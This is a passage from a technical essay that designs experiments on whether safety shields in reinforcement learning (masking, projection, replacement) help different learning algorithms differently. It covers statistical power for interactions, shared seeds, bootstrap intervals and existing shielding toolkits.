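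A common mistake, which the statistics blog Data Colada describes, is to infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not. Suppose the shield raises DQN's score by 10 points (95% interval 2 to 18) and PPO's by 6 points (95% interval −2 to 14). Only DQN's interval excludes zero, but the difference between the effects is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 15, so these results don't show that the shield works better for DQN.

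### Continuous actions and demonstrations

The continuous part tests A2C, PPO, SAC and TD3, again under four conditions: no shield, projection in the environment, the same projection with a penalty for corrections, and projection in the policy. With five tasks and ten runs for each combination of algorithm, condition and task, this part adds another 800 runs. At least one task should have a one-dimensional action, where projection can remove the learner's whole signal, and at least one should have a multidimensional action.

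Fast simulators make experiments of this size practical. Tomilin and colleagues completed hundreds of runs, each with 500 million steps, in two weeks on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same runs would have taken almost a year on an older benchmark. However, none of their methods blocks actions, so someone would first have to compute safe action sets for their robots. Projecting actions onto those sets within the policy would also slow training considerably.

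The imitation part needs two equally large sets of demonstrations. One contains only ordinary demonstrations. In the other, operators record half of the demonstrations with a safety filter on, so the data include examples of returning to the task after an intervention. Researchers then train networks on each set and test them both with the filter on and with it off. The filter should push the robot off its planned path, because a filter that only brakes along that path rarely puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation.

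The experiment should measure how much less the filter reduces success when the training data include recoveries. If success rates are near 50%, 100 trials in each of the four cells give this estimate a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and 400 trials reduce it to about 10. Experimenters should also train several networks on each data set, since one might do well by luck. Repeating the test with a vision-language-action model would show whether broad training can replace recovery demonstrations.

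### Predictions that could fail

If the shield is correct and the rule allows no risk, a shielded agent should never break the rule, whichever algorithm it uses. One violation would mean that the program has a bug or the model is wrong.

Theory also predicts that REINFORCE and PPO will perform worse when they record executed actions than when they record proposed ones, because the executed actions do not follow the policy's probabilities. The drop in performance should be much smaller for DQN and SAC. The prediction is wrong if the drop is about the same for all four.

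Poor results for PPO could have other causes, so a second test should target the proposed mechanism. In episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. But if the mechanism is right, the constant should change what a REINFORCE agent without a baseline learns from executed actions. A large positive constant should make the agent propose forbidden actions less often, and a large negative one should make it propose them more often. PPO should show the same pattern more weakly, mainly early in training. If the constant makes no difference to REINFORCE, the proposed mechanism is probably wrong.

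Masking should not harm any of the four discrete learners. If its effect still differs greatly between them, the learning record cannot be the only reason the algorithm matters. Differences in how the learners explore might be another reason.

For A2C, projection in the environment and projection in the policy should give the same results, as Markgraf and colleagues proved and observed. Two such agents with the same seed and no hardware randomness should match apart from rounding errors, so this comparison can also test the software. PPO, which their proof does not cover, is the more informative case. TD3 should stall more often when the projection is in the policy.

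### What to record

Five measures cover the three senses of transfer and the agent's dependence on its shield:

- **Violations**, during training and afterwards.
- **Return** from the task itself, without any penalty for interventions.
- **Intervention rate.**
- **Return and violations after the shield is removed.**
- **Running time**, including the time to build the shield.

The intervention rate needs a definition that works for every shield. A masked agent never proposes a forbidden action, so Krasowski and colleagues reported the size of the safe action set instead, which can't be compared with the share of steps on which a shield intervenes. A better measure is the total probability the policy assigns to forbidden actions before masking. For DQN, ignoring exploration, this is 1 if the highest-scoring action is forbidden and 0 otherwise.

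After removing the shield, researchers should test the agent in simulation and without further training. If it kept training, it could learn from its mistakes, and the results would mix what it learned behind the shield with what it learned later.

### Worse shields and larger networks

A perfect shield tests only half of the claim, because real shields have faults. Researchers could repeat the discrete part on two tasks with three faulty versions of each shield:

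- One is too strict and keeps the agent an extra cell away from every hazard.
- One lacks a rule and ignores one type of hazard.
- One has a wrong model, which assumes that the floor is half as slippery as it is.

This adds 720 runs, with three ways of applying the shield, four learners and ten runs each. The missing rule is especially interesting because the safety guarantee no longer covers every hazard, so the number of violations can depend on the learner again. Some learners might exploit the gap, while others might settle on a route that stays away from the uncovered hazard.

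Experiments could also vary a shield's strictness by degrees. Heck and colleagues tested three risk limits on each of three grid tasks, the largest with 21 × 15 cells, and measured both safety and how many actions each shield allowed. Testing several algorithms over a similar range would show whether PPO, for example, stops benefiting from a shield at a lower level of strictness than DQN.

To test scale, researchers could repeat the original four conditions on two tasks with networks 10 and 100 times as large, which would take 640 runs. Larger versions of the same grids would separate the effect of task size from that of network size. Replacing coordinates with images is riskier, because we would learn almost nothing from comparing shields on tasks where no method learns a useful policy. When Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on images, this happened on five of the eight tasks, even for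 PPO without any safety constraint.

### How many runs are enough

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Runs with different seeds begin with different network parameters and explore differently, so their results can vary widely. Tomilin and colleagues measured how the 95% interval for the final score narrows as runs are added. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. Three runs sometimes gave similar scores by chance, which made the interval misleadingly narrower than the one from 20 runs.

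Smaller effects take more runs to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example in which scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions then takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99 runs of each.

By the same formula, detecting a 5-point interaction takes more runs, with 32 in each of four cells, or 128 in total. As the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so detecting one of the same size takes four times as much data. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes 16 times as much.

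The shape of the interaction therefore affects how easy it is to detect, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out for psychology experiments. The interaction is large and fairly easy to detect when a shield helps one algorithm and harms another, as in the invented table, but it is harder to distinguish from chance when the shield helps both by different amounts.

Suppose scores on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 between runs on the same task. With ten seeds and five tasks, the standard error of an interaction between two algorithms is

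2 × 20 / √50 = 5.7 points

so the margin of error is about 11 points. The 800-run design could easily detect a 40-point interaction but could not distinguish 5 points from zero. An 80% chance of detecting 5 points would require about 100 seeds per combination, or 8,000 runs.

### Sharing seeds

Using the same seeds with and without the shield may reduce the noise at no extra cost. If a lucky maze or a good starting network helps both agents, that luck cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula:

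variance with shared seeds = variance with separate seeds − (2/n) × covariance

Here n is the number of seeds, and the covariance measures how closely the two conditions' results rise and fall together. In Sharma's economic simulation, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, each run is about as informative as ten independent runs.

Sharing seeds may help less in experiments with shields. After the first override, the two agents see different states, and their histories can soon have little in common. If their results are uncorrelated, sharing seeds doesn't affect the precision of the estimate, but a negative correlation makes it less precise. A small pilot study could measure the correlation. Sharing seeds between DQN and PPO would probably help less, since the two algorithms use their random numbers differently.

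### Averages and intervals

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend summarising scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. A few extreme scores therefore have little influence on it, and it varies less between repeated experiments than the median does.

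For shields, though, the discarded runs may be the ones that matter. Suppose two of an algorithm's ten runs stall at 0 because of action aliasing and the other eight score 80. Its ordinary mean is 64, but its interquartile mean is 80, which is higher than that of an algorithm that scores 75 in every run and never stalls. The experiment should therefore also report how many runs stalled. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score, would show the difference. At a score of 50, the first algorithm's curve is at 80% and the second's is at 100%.

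Agarwal and colleagues calculate the intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program draws ten scores at random from the ten available, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the result from all tasks and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these results form the interval. To get an interval for the interaction, the program recalculates the interaction each time. If the conditions share seeds, it must draw their scores in pairs. As an example of current practice, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 shared seeds and 50,000 resamples.

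Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were reliable with ten runs on each of 26 Atari games, but too narrow with three. Ten runs on five tasks provide 50 scores rather than 260, so ten runs may not be enough here. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but suggests checking whether the scores suit a method that needs less data, such as Student's t.

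Testing many combinations also risks false positives. Four algorithms form six pairs, and testing each pair under three shielded conditions gives 18 interactions. Even if none were real, about one of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a Bonferroni correction, which here means using 99.7% intervals. Choosing two or three main comparisons before training starts would lose less precision.

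### A toolkit for the discrete part

Software for much of the discrete experiment already exists. Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TempestPy, which connects their shield-building program Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments. Users previously had to convert Tempest's output for their learning software by hand.

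MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters. It automatically writes a formal model of each grid, so the model matches the environment. TempestPy uses this model to build a shield with a chosen risk threshold. The user can apply the shield as a mask or as a replacement.

Pranger and Könighofer tested masks with PPO on two grids, with five runs per condition. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction of a tile's tilt. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. With shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

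In the other grid, a patrolling opponent can catch the agent. The shield blocks any action that could lead to capture if the opponent makes the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught and its reward stayed low.

These results show that the masks work well with PPO, but not whether they help PPO more or less than other learners. The proposed test would require adding masks to DQN, REINFORCE and discrete SAC. The replacement shield already works with any learner that chooses from a list of actions, though Pranger and Könighofer warn that its corrections may bias learning. It sits between the agent and the environment, so an ordinary learner records the actions it proposes, even when the shield replaces them. To record executed actions instead, the shield must report them and each learner's code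 must store them. Redrawing from the policy also requires connecting the shield to the policy.

The two grids could be two of the five tasks. The vehicle with momentum would make a good third, because its shield must look several steps ahead. The other two could come from the shielding tutorials in MASA-Safe-RL, another shielding library, which include small versions of Pac-Man and FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice with holes in it. The library is at an early stage and so far provides only basic tabular learners.

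Tempest can only handle small environments because it lists every state of the model individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator. Until then, the continuous part of the experiment will need shields from another source.
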